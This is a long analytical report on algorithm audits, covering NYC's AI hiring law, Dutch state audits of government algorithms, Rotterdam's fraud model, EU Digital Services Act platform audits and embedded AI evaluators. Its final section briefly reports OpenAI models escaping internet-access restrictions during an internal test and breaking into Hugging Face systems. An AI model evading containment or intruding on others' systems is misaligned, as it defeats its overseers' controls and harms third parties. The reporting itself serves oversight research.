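In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged the enforcement system "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints, but the city's 311 hotline misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls, which never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits.

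The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with, for example, the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. These were not confirmed violations, but the gap suggests that the department could miss defects even in documents anyone can download. Because the department took the 32 names from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of companies with posted audits, its review could find poor audits but not employers that had failed to post a required one.

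The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint instructions, better tracking, more technical help and closer checks of the yearly audits. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to research why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violators without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, though it might review some of them.

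Those refusals weaken the department's first point, because an agency that waits for complaints will see little evidence of violations that candidates cannot detect. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller disagreed, and the department's reference to its limited resources suggests that money was at least part of the obstacle.

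By late 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani had expanded the department's budget and staff, and it had a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and had made algorithmic decisions an early priority, along with pricing and subscriptions. The law firm advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. In the autumn, Levine set out a strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study and a public report on how such tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement should make more audits public, but it would not by itself make a pooled ratio more informative.

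### What a candidate can infer

A candidate who finds a posted audit can infer that the employer probably uses the tool and that someone calculated ratios for it. A low ratio for the candidate's group is a reason for caution, although the figures may come from other employers or jobs. A high ratio offers some reassurance if the data are recent, come largely from this employer and this kind of job, and include few people with unknown demographics. But a high ratio doesn't show that the tool picks good employees, or that it treats older or disabled applicants fairly.

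Finding no audit is much less informative than finding one. Suppose half of all employers use a tool that the law covers and one in ten of those posts its audit, so that 5% of all employers have one online, about the share in Wright and colleagues' sample. A candidate who finds no audit should lower their estimate of the chance that the employer uses such a tool from 50% to about 47%. The true proportions are unknown, but as long as posting is this rare, a missing audit is weak evidence that the employer doesn't use a tool and no evidence that any tool it does use is fair.

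Most candidates will not get to weigh the evidence, because the audits are hard to find. The students often failed to find the documents within half an hour, and only 31% of the items they thought might be audit reports were audit reports. Wright and colleagues concluded that none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. They tested whether people could find and use the audits, but did not measure whether reading one changed anyone's trust in the employer. Even a candidate who understood every figure would have nothing to compare it with, because no law requires employers to publish the same ratios for their human reviewers.

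## Dutch government algorithms examined by state auditors

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), which checks the national accounts, decides for itself which government algorithms to examine. It writes its own criteria and publishes what it finds. Dutch ministries do not choose their auditor, whereas in New York each employer or its software vendor chooses and pays the auditor.

### An auditor that ministries do not hire

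Dutch law entitles the Court to inspect the records of ministries and many other bodies that carry out public tasks, whereas the pymetrics auditors saw only what their contract allowed. The state budget funds the Court, so the Court has no client to lose over a harsh report.

The Court reports to parliament and audits the ministers' annual reports each year. Parliament can discharge a minister (formally approve how the minister handled the year's money) only after receiving the Court's approval of the national accounts. The Court also follows up on problems it has found. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026) lists the justice ministry's unresolved shortcomings and the progress on each. One is the minister's weak coordination of the criminal justice system, where cases take too long. The House of Representatives had made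 better insight into these delays a condition of discharge for 2024. The minister did not fully meet the House's conditions, and the Court upgraded the problem to a "serious shortcoming". The Court can recommend that a minister change an algorithm but cannot order it, and parliament may or may not press the recommendation.

### The audit framework

When the Court began studying algorithms, the government had no common set of basic requirements for them. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) introduced one, which the Court had developed in consultation with government organisations. It has five parts:

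- Governance covers the algorithm's purpose, who is responsible for it, and what outside suppliers have agreed to do.
- Model and data covers whether the algorithm works as intended and whether anyone checks it for bias.
- Privacy covers the duties under data-protection law.
- IT controls cover who can open or change the system, and whether it keeps logs and back-ups.
- Ethics covers human autonomy, preventing harm, fairness, and explainability and transparency. The Court drew partly on the European Commission's 2019 guidelines for these principles and attached them to questions in the other four parts.

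The auditors base each question on a risk. For example, an organisation that does not monitor an algorithm cannot control it, so the auditors ask whether the organisation regularly checks the algorithm's availability, performance and compliance with current law. The Central Judicial Collection Agency uses an algorithm to send traffic fines to the right address. According to Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the agency had a written agreement with the vehicle authority on service quality, and the auditors saw that the agency regularly monitored availability, performance and disruptions.

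The auditors rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, based on documents, interviews and what they observed during the interviews. They then rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective safeguard meant a high risk by default, though the context or other measures could lower it. At least two auditors assessed each algorithm, and the organisation could respond before the scores became final. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any key element, such as monitoring, bias or access. Publishing the code was not a key element, so an algorithm could pass even if the public couldn't see its code.

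### The 2022 audit of nine algorithms

For its 2022 audit, the Court chose algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses and that it thought organisations were most likely to be using improperly. It also wanted a mix of policy areas and techniques. Because the Court selected for likely problems, the results do not show how common problems are across the government, as it warned. It considered only algorithms in use at the time, which excluded a model that the benefits office had used until July 2020 to select applications for manual checks. The data-protection authority had found the model's use of nationality discriminatory.

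Three of the nine met the framework:

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result | Main problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver-testing office | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Met | |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to addresses | Met | |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments to check | Met | |
| Enterprise agency | Scores applications for COVID-19 business support | Not met | IT controls |
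| Benefits office | Helps decide housing-benefit applications | Not met | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps decide state-pension applications | Not met | IT controls |
| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Not met | No bias check or privacy assessment; IT controls |
| Migration directorate | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | Not met | Poor agreements with supplier; IT controls |
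| Identity-data office | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Not met | Poor agreements with supplier; no privacy assessment; IT controls |

Six organisations did not know whether only the staff who needed to could access or change the algorithm and its data. This was the most common failure, and it was not specific to AI. The Court had reported weak IT controls across the government for years. With an algorithm, the consequences can be serious, because anyone who can change a pension system's code may be able to change how it decides on pensions.

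The identity-data office had outsourced its photo-checking software under a contract with no clear terms about the algorithm. It did not know which variables the software used, so it could not check whether the software rejected people of some nationalities more often. The Court's legal powers did not solve this, because the office itself lacked the information.

Most of the organisations did not check for bias, and the auditors did not measure it themselves. Without those checks, the Court concluded that it could not rule out bias in some of the algorithms, but it did not determine whether any group was worse off. The concern was most concrete for the police, whose model was trained on past crime data. If officers had once watched certain neighbourhoods more closely, they would have recorded more crime there, and the model would probably direct them to the same neighbourhoods again.

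The Court noted that algorithms were often not a black box to auditors, who had seen the models and could broadly explain how they worked. This finding is less impressive because seven of the nine algorithms were technically simple, such as decision trees and data matching. The two complex ones, the photo checker and the police model, failed the audit.

The Court also cited research that found citizens were less interested in knowing technical details than in knowing about privacy, human control and the reason for using an algorithm. The audit did not test whether its findings changed anyone's trust in the government.

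### How the ministries responded

The state secretary for digitisation asked the ministries' own technology and privacy officers whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms while the organisations fixed the problems. She concluded from their assessments that the risks were sufficiently under control for the time being. These assessments were weaker evidence than the audit, because the officers worked inside the organisations that had just failed it. She also promised further talks with each organisation and a letter to parliament before the summer.

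Several organisations did not fully accept the conclusions of the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The Court replied that its framework was based on existing laws and standards, including an international standard for information security. It called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying and urged the responsible minister to make them address the risks.

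### A wider survey and two later audits

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they used or had used. All of them replied, and they listed 433 systems, 120 of them in use at the time. *Focus on AI in central government* (2024, published in Dutch as *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*) reports that the organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems. For 35% of those in use, they did not know whether the systems performed as expected. Only 5% of all the systems were in the government's public Algorithm Register.

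The organisations reported these figures themselves, and the Court did not audit each system to check them. They also cover many harmless tools, since about two-thirds of the systems mainly support internal work, such as turning speech into text.

The risk labels deserve more suspicion. Organisations classed most of their systems as "minimal risk", but the Court saw an incentive to choose a low label because high-risk systems will have to meet extra legal requirements. Many labels were assigned informally. In slides on the survey, van Noordt (2024) quotes one organisation that expected to "have to reclassify some systems" once it assessed them properly.

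When asked about the survey, the government said in a reply published by the Tweede Kamer (the House of Representatives) that the EU's AI Act would soon make risk assessments compulsory for high-risk systems, and that tools already existed for assessing other systems. But the requirement does not apply yet, and it will cover only systems labelled high-risk, which gives organisations a reason to avoid that label.

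The Court has continued to audit individual algorithms, three a year, according to a letter to parliament from the junior interior minister (Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). In 2026 the Court reported on the iTrechter, which the police use to search data from number-plate cameras for patterns that suggest crime. Officers decide which "hits" to follow up, and a single hit is not enough to justify using police powers. The auditors checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. For instance, a public prosecutor has to approve each search profile in advance.

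However, the police had not done the privacy assessment the law requires, the same gap the Court had found in their crime-forecasting model four years earlier. The team the auditors studied also did not track what its hits led to, so nobody could work out how often the system was right.

The second audit shows how much an auditor can report while keeping an algorithm secret. Dutch customs uses thousands of risk profiles to choose which shipments to inspect, including hundreds for military goods and civilian goods with military uses. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026) omits all details of how the profiles work, for security reasons, but discloses that some of the profiles examined had produced no hits or only one in 2024, that another had the wrong settings, and that customs could not show how effective the profiles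 were. Parliament can see from these findings that an important control may not be working, and publishing them gives smugglers little useful information.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam has its own audit office, the Rekenkamer Rotterdam, which is separate from the national Court. Its best-known algorithm case concerns a model the city introduced in 2017 to score welfare recipients' risk of fraud. The scores drew on details ranging from addresses to mental health history. According to *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, an investigation by the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports, the city had automatically put thousands of high-scoring recipients under investigation since 2018, and hundreds had lost their benefits.

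Accenture, the city's technology partner, promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" from the model, and the alderman Richard Moti said there was no bias in the algorithm's input or output, according to the Pulitzer Center.

In April 2021 the audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, contradicted them in *Gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), warning that the model could produce biased results, for example because it used low literacy, which can stand in for ethnic background. The city had not taken enough precautions against this. Nobody could trace the city's ethical choices, and recipients could not properly see what part the algorithm had played when the city called them in. The city accepted all six of the office's recommendations.

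A trade union and a civil rights group went further and asked the city council to halt the profiling until it was clear whether it could be lawful (FNV en Platform Burgerrechten, 2021). The city paused the model later that year, after the auditors' findings, but did not concede that the model discriminated. According to a ministerial answer of March 2022, published by the Tweede Kamer, the city maintained that it critically examined whether its variables were discriminatory and accepted that it should record those checks better.

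Meanwhile, journalists were trying to obtain the model itself. Lighthouse Reports (2023) sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries. Only Rotterdam provided the model file, after a year of negotiations, according to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023). The city accidentally included the training data in the source code of charts it sent the reporters.

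With both, Lighthouse Reports and WIRED rebuilt the system and tested how it scored people. They found that it was inaccurate and discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Being a woman, a parent, young or not fluent in Dutch raised a person's score. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

The national Court's 2022 report describes how a model can acquire such a bias without anyone intending it. For example, a city may have investigated one kind of fraud, such as hiding a live-in partner, more intensively than others. Its records then contain many such cases, so a model trained on them is better at predicting this kind of fraud. If women commit it more often than men, the model flags more women. Investigators then check more women and find more violations among them, which seems to confirm the model's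 predictions.

### What each investigation of the model revealed

The audit office could report that the model might be biased and that the city was badly placed to notice. The journalists had the model file, so they could test the scores directly, which policy documents do not allow. Their tests showed that the model was biased and which traits raised a score.

The audit nevertheless had the advantage of coming almost two years earlier, and the city paused the model without waiting for proof of discrimination. The auditors also explained why the problem had gone unnoticed, which readers could not learn from a model file. No one had overall responsibility for algorithms, developers and users did not coordinate enough, and the city did not evaluate whether algorithms worked better than its older methods.

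Full disclosure also had a drawback, because the training data contained personal information about people on welfare. An audit office with the same files could have run similar tests in confidence and published only the results. The case is therefore a strong argument for testing a model as well as reviewing its paperwork, but a weaker argument for making everything public. However, it is not clear that anyone would have run the tests without the journalists.

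The audit office later examined the city's algorithms again at the council's request. Its second report, *Kleur bekennen*, was also critical but much milder, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*.

### Should the state do the auditing itself?

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) considered who should audit the most advanced general-purpose AI models. They compared auditing in nine industries, mostly in the United States, and divided each audit into three steps: designing it, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only supervise the auditors.

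Public involvement tended to be greater under four conditions: the information was sensitive, checking a company's claims was expensive, the risks were uncertain, and failures could badly hurt outsiders. Stein and colleagues argue that all four apply to the riskiest tests of advanced AI, especially those that require access to a model's internals. They propose that public bodies take part directly in these tests. Under public supervision, private firms could handle most governance and security audits, along with tests that need only a model's outputs.

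Private auditors may already have the staff and expertise that governments are said to lack, and they can often adapt faster. Stein and colleagues argue that a public body can still build up its skills by doing audits, since AI auditing is a young field in which everyone is still learning. They accept that this would be expensive and estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of staff, as in nuclear safety.

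The reply is reasonable, but the comparison gives it only limited support. The nine cases show who audits each industry, but Stein and colleagues did not measure how well the audits work. They assume that a regime is effective when the type of auditor suits the conditions, and they call their staffing estimate a first approximation.

The Dutch experience supports part of the reply. The Court of Audit wrote a framework where none existed and was applying it to police and customs systems within a few years. But it mainly learned to check governance, privacy and IT controls, work that Stein and colleagues would largely leave to private firms. They want the state to concentrate on testing the models, which journalists did in Rotterdam.

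## The European Union's yearly audits of large online platforms

The largest online platforms in the European Union must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and publish the report. This duty comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on how platforms handle illegal content, advertising and the algorithms that choose what users see. The platforms pick their own auditors, as employers do in New York, but the law gives these auditors access to internal systems. Because the reports cover largely the same duties each year, readers can check whether a fault from one year was still there the next.

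The audits respond to a problem with the figures that platforms had long published about themselves. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, notes that critics often questioned how reliable and complete these figures were and called for someone to verify them.

### Who audits whom, and under what rules

The duty applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates these services and enforces the Act against them. The designated services include Facebook, TikTok, X, Google Search, AliExpress, Zalando and Pornhub. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine and Reddit and Roblox as platforms in August 2026.

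Under Article 37 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the platform must pay for the audit, but the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or the year after the audit, and may audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions.

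The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). They require "reasonable" assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence. For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- "Positive" means that the platform complied.
- "Positive with comments" means that it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the platform's own benchmarks.
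- "Negative" means that it did not comply.

An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why.

The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which is negative if even one conclusion is negative. This makes it much less informative than the conclusions on individual duties. If an auditor checks 50 duties and a platform has an independent 6% chance of failing each one, the chance that it passes all 50 is 0.94 to the power of 50, or about 5%. The overall opinion would then be negative about 95% of the time, even though the platform would meet 94% of its duties on average.

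If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report" that sets out what it will do. It may reject a recommendation, but must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken.

Under Article 42, the platform sends the audit report to the Commission and to the regulator in the country where it is established. It must publish the report within three months of receiving it, together with its implementation report and its own assessment of the risks its service creates. Before publication, the platform may remove confidential information and anything that could endanger its users, public security or the security of its service. The regulators still receive the complete text and the reasons for each removal, so they, unlike ordinary readers, can check whether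 the platform is hiding bad news.

### Whose standard the auditor applies

Many of the duties are vaguely worded. For example, platforms must handle users' complaints "without undue delay" and suspend people who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. An auditor has to decide what these words require before checking whether a platform complied.

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, examined how auditors did this in the first reports, published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY, which audited Facebook, mostly copied the text of the law as its criterion and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. Facebook had defined "without undue delay" as 72 hours for complaints. It treated seven violations in a year as "frequent", which led to a 24-hour block. EY had agreed in its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, not to give opinions on how to interpret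 the law. EY could therefore check whether Facebook met its 72-hour target but not whether 72 hours was soon enough. The pymetrics auditors had accepted a similar limit when they agreed not to question the four-fifths rule.

Holznagel objects that such an audit measures compliance with the platform's reading of the law, whereas Article 37 calls for an assessment of compliance with the law itself. Auditors who interpreted the law for themselves would sometimes disagree, but Holznagel considers this an advantage, because several informed readings can help settle what a new law means.

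The Commission's rules partly encourage the practice, because auditors must base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks. If a platform meets its own benchmark and the auditor has remarks on that benchmark, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". Holznagel argues that this can only cover the choice of metrics, not the meaning of the law. That reading fits Article 37 better, but the rules also give some support to the broader reading, which an auditor may prefer in order to avoid a dispute with a client. Publishing the benchmarks is still useful, since outsiders can now criticise the seven-violation threshold even if the auditor did not.

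### X's recommender system over two years

Article 34 of the Act requires platforms to assess the "systemic" risks of their services, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to public debate. They must consider how their recommender systems, the algorithms that select and rank what each user sees, influence those risks. Under the Commission's rules on audits, the auditor must check how the platform analysed such factors, whether it identified them properly, and how far they influence the risks.

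*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes how the consultancy FTI Consulting applied this criterion to X in 2024. FTI looked for evidence in X's risk assessment and found basic gaps in how the company had examined the influence of its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but did not produce it.

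FTI also criticised X's analysis of its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline content online but limits how widely it spreads. X had treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk. FTI expected it to also consider that leaving the content up could add to the risk.

FTI gave a negative conclusion on both this duty and the duty to reduce the risks. In its implementation report, X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission was already investigating, that the scope of the duties was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. X then replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO, which gave no conclusion in 2025 on the duties under investigation. BDO stated in its audit report (X, 2025) that it had not examined X's separate implementation report.

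After two audits, the public knows that X's analysis of its recommender system was inadequate in 2024, but not whether X has since improved the analysis. FTI's criticism concerned how X had studied the system and did not establish that the system spread illegal content.

### What auditors did with access to the code

According to Holznagel, EY's first audit of YouTube inspected the documentation and code of the recommender system and found that the main parameters matched YouTube's public description. Few outsiders could have verified this. The audit is a good example of auditability without disclosure, because readers learned that a public statement about confidential code was accurate without seeing the code themselves.

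However, EY stated in its report that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte, two other large accounting firms, included similar statements in their reports. EY's reason was that algorithms may not work as intended and may introduce bias. Holznagel argues that these are reasons to examine an algorithm more closely.

The Commission's rules require auditors to test an algorithm only where they have "reasonable doubts" or consider tests necessary, which leaves them some discretion. Holznagel thinks research, journalism and whistleblowers had already given auditors enough reason for doubt. Auditors could, for example, run the system in a simulated environment or try to defeat its safeguards, but Holznagel found little sign of broad testing in the reports.

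Article 38 requires platforms to offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling the user. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this option selected when users returned. EY did not mention the problem, though a fairly simple test, such as choosing the option and returning later, might have revealed it.

### Duties without a conclusion

BDO gave no conclusion on parts of X's conduct, following a practice that other auditors had established in the first year. EY had given no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG had given none on six for TikTok. These included some of the most important provisions, on systemic risks, the protection of minors and researchers' access to data. EY explained that the Commission was investigating the platforms and might have significant evidence that EY had not seen.

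Albert traces the practice to guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Albert suspects that the auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

Some caution is reasonable, since an auditor who claims high confidence should not ignore evidence that may exist elsewhere, and the Act allows an auditor to explain why it reached no opinion. But Holznagel points out that Article 37 does not exempt duties under investigation, and that EY itself reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. FTI's audit of X had also shown that an auditor could reach conclusions during an investigation. FTI did omit some duties, but according to the report that X (2024) published, the reason was too little evidence for any level of assurance, rather than the investigation.

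Holznagel has the better argument because the Commission's rules call for more testing when an auditor has reasonable doubts, which outside warnings can raise. An open investigation is a fairly clear warning, yet most auditors responded to it by drawing fewer conclusions.

### Comparing the reports from 2024, 2025 and 2026

Deloitte counted almost 3,000 pages in the first 19 reports. The second set, from late 2025, contained 23 reports because four more services had published their first. Two others, the marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had not published theirs by December 2025. The most detailed comparison is KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG is a DSA auditor, so it has an interest in the system's reputation, but it also reported unflattering results.

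In 2024, KPMG counted 18 negative reports out of 19, with Wikipedia the exception. In 2025, 19 of the 23 reports were negative overall. The pornography site Stripchat received a positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because of the Commission's investigations.

The conclusions on single duties changed more:

| Share of conclusions that were negative | 2024 | 2025 |
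| --- | --- | --- |
| All duties | 11% | 6% |
| Recommender systems (four duties) | 13–25% | 0% |
| Manipulative interface design | 26% | 5% |
| Processing reports of illegal content | 36% | 14% |
| Telling people what the platform decided about their report | 15% | 43% |
| Giving priority to reports from officially trusted organisations | 0% | 23% |

Positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%. KPMG describes this as steady improvement, but the figures support a weaker claim. The three shares for each year add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out duties on which auditors gave no conclusion. A platform could fail the same 10 of 100 duties two years in a row, but have an auditor who gives no conclusion on five of them in the second year. Its negative share would fall from 10% to about 5% (5 of 95), although the platform had changed nothing. X had the most critical auditor in 2024 but received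 no negative conclusion on any single duty in 2025. The second year's audits also included new platforms. One platform can change the result for a single duty by about five percentage points.

Still, some audit recommendations had an effect. KPMG found that platforms now generally disclosed the main parameters of their recommender systems, and that the remaining comments were mostly about how clearly the platforms explained them. Many gave too little detail on how much weight each parameter carries. A user might learn that viewing history affects their recommendations but not whether it matters more than other factors.

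Platforms carried out other recommendations only partly. The Act requires them to assess the risks of any new feature likely to have a critical impact before they launch it. In 2024, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search each recommended clearer policies on when this duty applies. A year later, KPMG found that auditors were still asking platforms to better document their assessments of new features. It also found little evidence that platforms' quick fixes to their handling of illegal content would last.

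Wikipedia went from being the only service with no negative conclusions to having the highest share of them. KPMG's method may exaggerate this change, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law and KPMG applied that opinion to every duty in the article.

The third set began to appear in late 2026. Some reports were still missing when Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed it on 1 December in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, so it is too early to compare the overall distribution of opinions. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to follow the recommendation to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy, but FTI rejected that reasoning.

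The 2026 reports also suggest that auditors could rely less on benchmarks that platforms set for themselves by using the guidelines on protecting minors that the Commission published in July 2025. The guidelines reject, for example, the common practice of simply asking users how old they are. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their own practices with the guidelines. They are not binding, but Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* predicts that they will shape the audits.

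### X's audits and the Commission's fine

On 5 December 2025, days after the second set of reports appeared, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. According to Compact, the grounds included poor transparency about advertising and a verification badge that misled users. KPMG adds that X's public archive of advertisements lacked essential data and was hard to access. The Commission also found that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data.

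BDO's audit, which covered August 2024 to June 2025, contained no negative conclusion on these duties. Its overall opinion was still negative, which KPMG attributes to the number of open investigations. That is an odd basis, because the Commission's rules require a negative conclusion on at least one duty for a negative opinion. The audit reported that the Commission was investigating X, which readers could already have known, but identified none of the breaches the Commission was about to announce.

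FTI's 2024 audit came closer, since it reached negative conclusions in areas the Commission was investigating. But its main criticisms concerned systemic risks, which the Commission's decision did not cover, so the fine neither confirms nor refutes them. Albert notes that the Commission bases its decisions on its own findings, and that it is unclear whether FTI's work informs the continuing investigation. X is contesting the fine in court, and the US government has announced it will support the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

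Similarly, AliExpress's auditor, KPMG, gave no conclusion in 2024 on the company's main duties concerning systemic risks because the Commission was investigating it. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods.

Two companies are not enough to judge the whole system, and an auditor and a regulator may examine different periods. However, the Commission's requests for information suggest a wider mismatch between auditors and the regulator. According to KPMG's ranking, these requests most often concern systemic risks, followed by recommender systems. In 2025, auditors gave no conclusion on systemic risks for nearly a fifth of services, and they did not give any service a negative conclusion on recommender systems.

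### Rituals of comfort and "audit washing"

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made a general case against this kind of auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that when an activity is hard to inspect, auditors tend to inspect the organisation's own controls instead. Organisations then produce procedures and records that auditors can check. This ritual reassures the public that somebody is in charge without telling them much about the activity itself. Power also argued that scandals rarely discredit auditing, because the usual response to a failed audit is to demand more audits.

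"Audit washing" is a related charge, named by analogy with greenwashing. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu applied the term to AI in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), warning that an inadequate audit can hide a system's problems and help a company look responsible. Power's argument does not require anyone to intend this, whereas a company accused of audit washing benefits from the weak audit and may have sought it.

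The DSA audits strongly support Power's argument. Albert reviewed how all 19 of the first reports dealt with systemic risks and found that auditors had mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process and linked each risk to a measure. For example, auditors advised platforms to write a policy on when to assess new features, but avoided saying that a particular feature should have been assessed. Albert thinks that even FTI's more critical approach could encourage platforms to improve their paperwork instead of their services.

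The many negative opinions may make these audits less reassuring, but the worst results concern matters that are easy to check, such as whether a platform told people what it had decided about their reports. On systemic risks, only X received a negative conclusion in 2024. In 2025, about 5% of services received one on identifying risks and 9% on reducing them. These figures represent one or two services each, and X was not among them. Auditors have become slightly more willing to criticise other companies on these duties, but the numbers are tiny.

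Reading the reports in order gives a better reply. Someone who saw only BDO's 2025 report would find no negative conclusion on any individual duty at X. The earlier documents show that a previous auditor had found serious gaps, that X had refused to act on its recommendations, and that X had then hired an auditor from a coalition whose guidance made the auditor likely to stay silent on those duties. The sequence doesn't prove why X switched. The Act allows a change of auditor, and some other EU rules require one from time to time to protect independence. But Albert could allege a convenient switch only because the earlier reports were public. Of the 19 services with two reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors, so switching was not a general pattern.

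Pornhub's reports are useful in the same way. A single negative conclusion might reflect a problem that the company is about to fix. A second one, alongside a written refusal, shows a settled disagreement between the company and its auditor, which a regulator can take up. Regular reports can show how a company responds to criticism even when each audit is shallow. But if auditors only check documents, even three years of reports would not show whether a recommender system harms its users.

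It is also unclear how many people these reports reach. They are so long and legalistic that Tech Policy Press, where Scott and Jahangir write, built a tool that lets AI assistants search them and compare them across years. Scott and Jahangir stress that the documents do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. None of these analyses measured whether the reports changed users' trust. If the reports do affect trust, they probably do so mainly through journalists, researchers and regulators who read them on the public's behalf.

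The Commission is now collecting evidence for an evaluation of the Act, as it announced in *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT is among the next services to face audits. Under the Commission's rules, the first audit covers a period that starts four months after a service learns of its designation, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that start. If a service is designated in August 2026, its report is due by about December 2027, and the public may have to wait until March 2028 to read it.

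## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

ChatGPT's first EU audit is still some way off, but its maker OpenAI and rival Anthropic have already let a few outside researchers examine parts of their internal systems. These researchers, called embedded evaluators, work inside the companies with access to non-public systems and records. The companies admitted them voluntarily and negotiated the terms, as pymetrics had done with its auditors. Two of the evaluators have published their terms with OpenAI in some detail, so outsiders can compare what the company's chief executive promised in September 2026 with what the company granted in November.

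### What tests of a finished model miss

Outside evaluators have usually received a model shortly before its release and tested it through an external interface. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that this black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has since made a broader case that also covers the company developing the model. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three main reasons why tests of the final version fall short.

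One reason to embed evaluators is that the worst harm may come before release. AI companies use their newest models for their own research and programming, often long before customers get them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent case in which OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during an internal test, then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. That is a good argument against relying on late tests, but it doesn't show that an embedded evaluator would have caught the problem.

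Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. For example, they depend on whether the company monitors every place where staff use the model, and on how staff respond to alarms. An outsider who can only send the model questions learns nothing about either.

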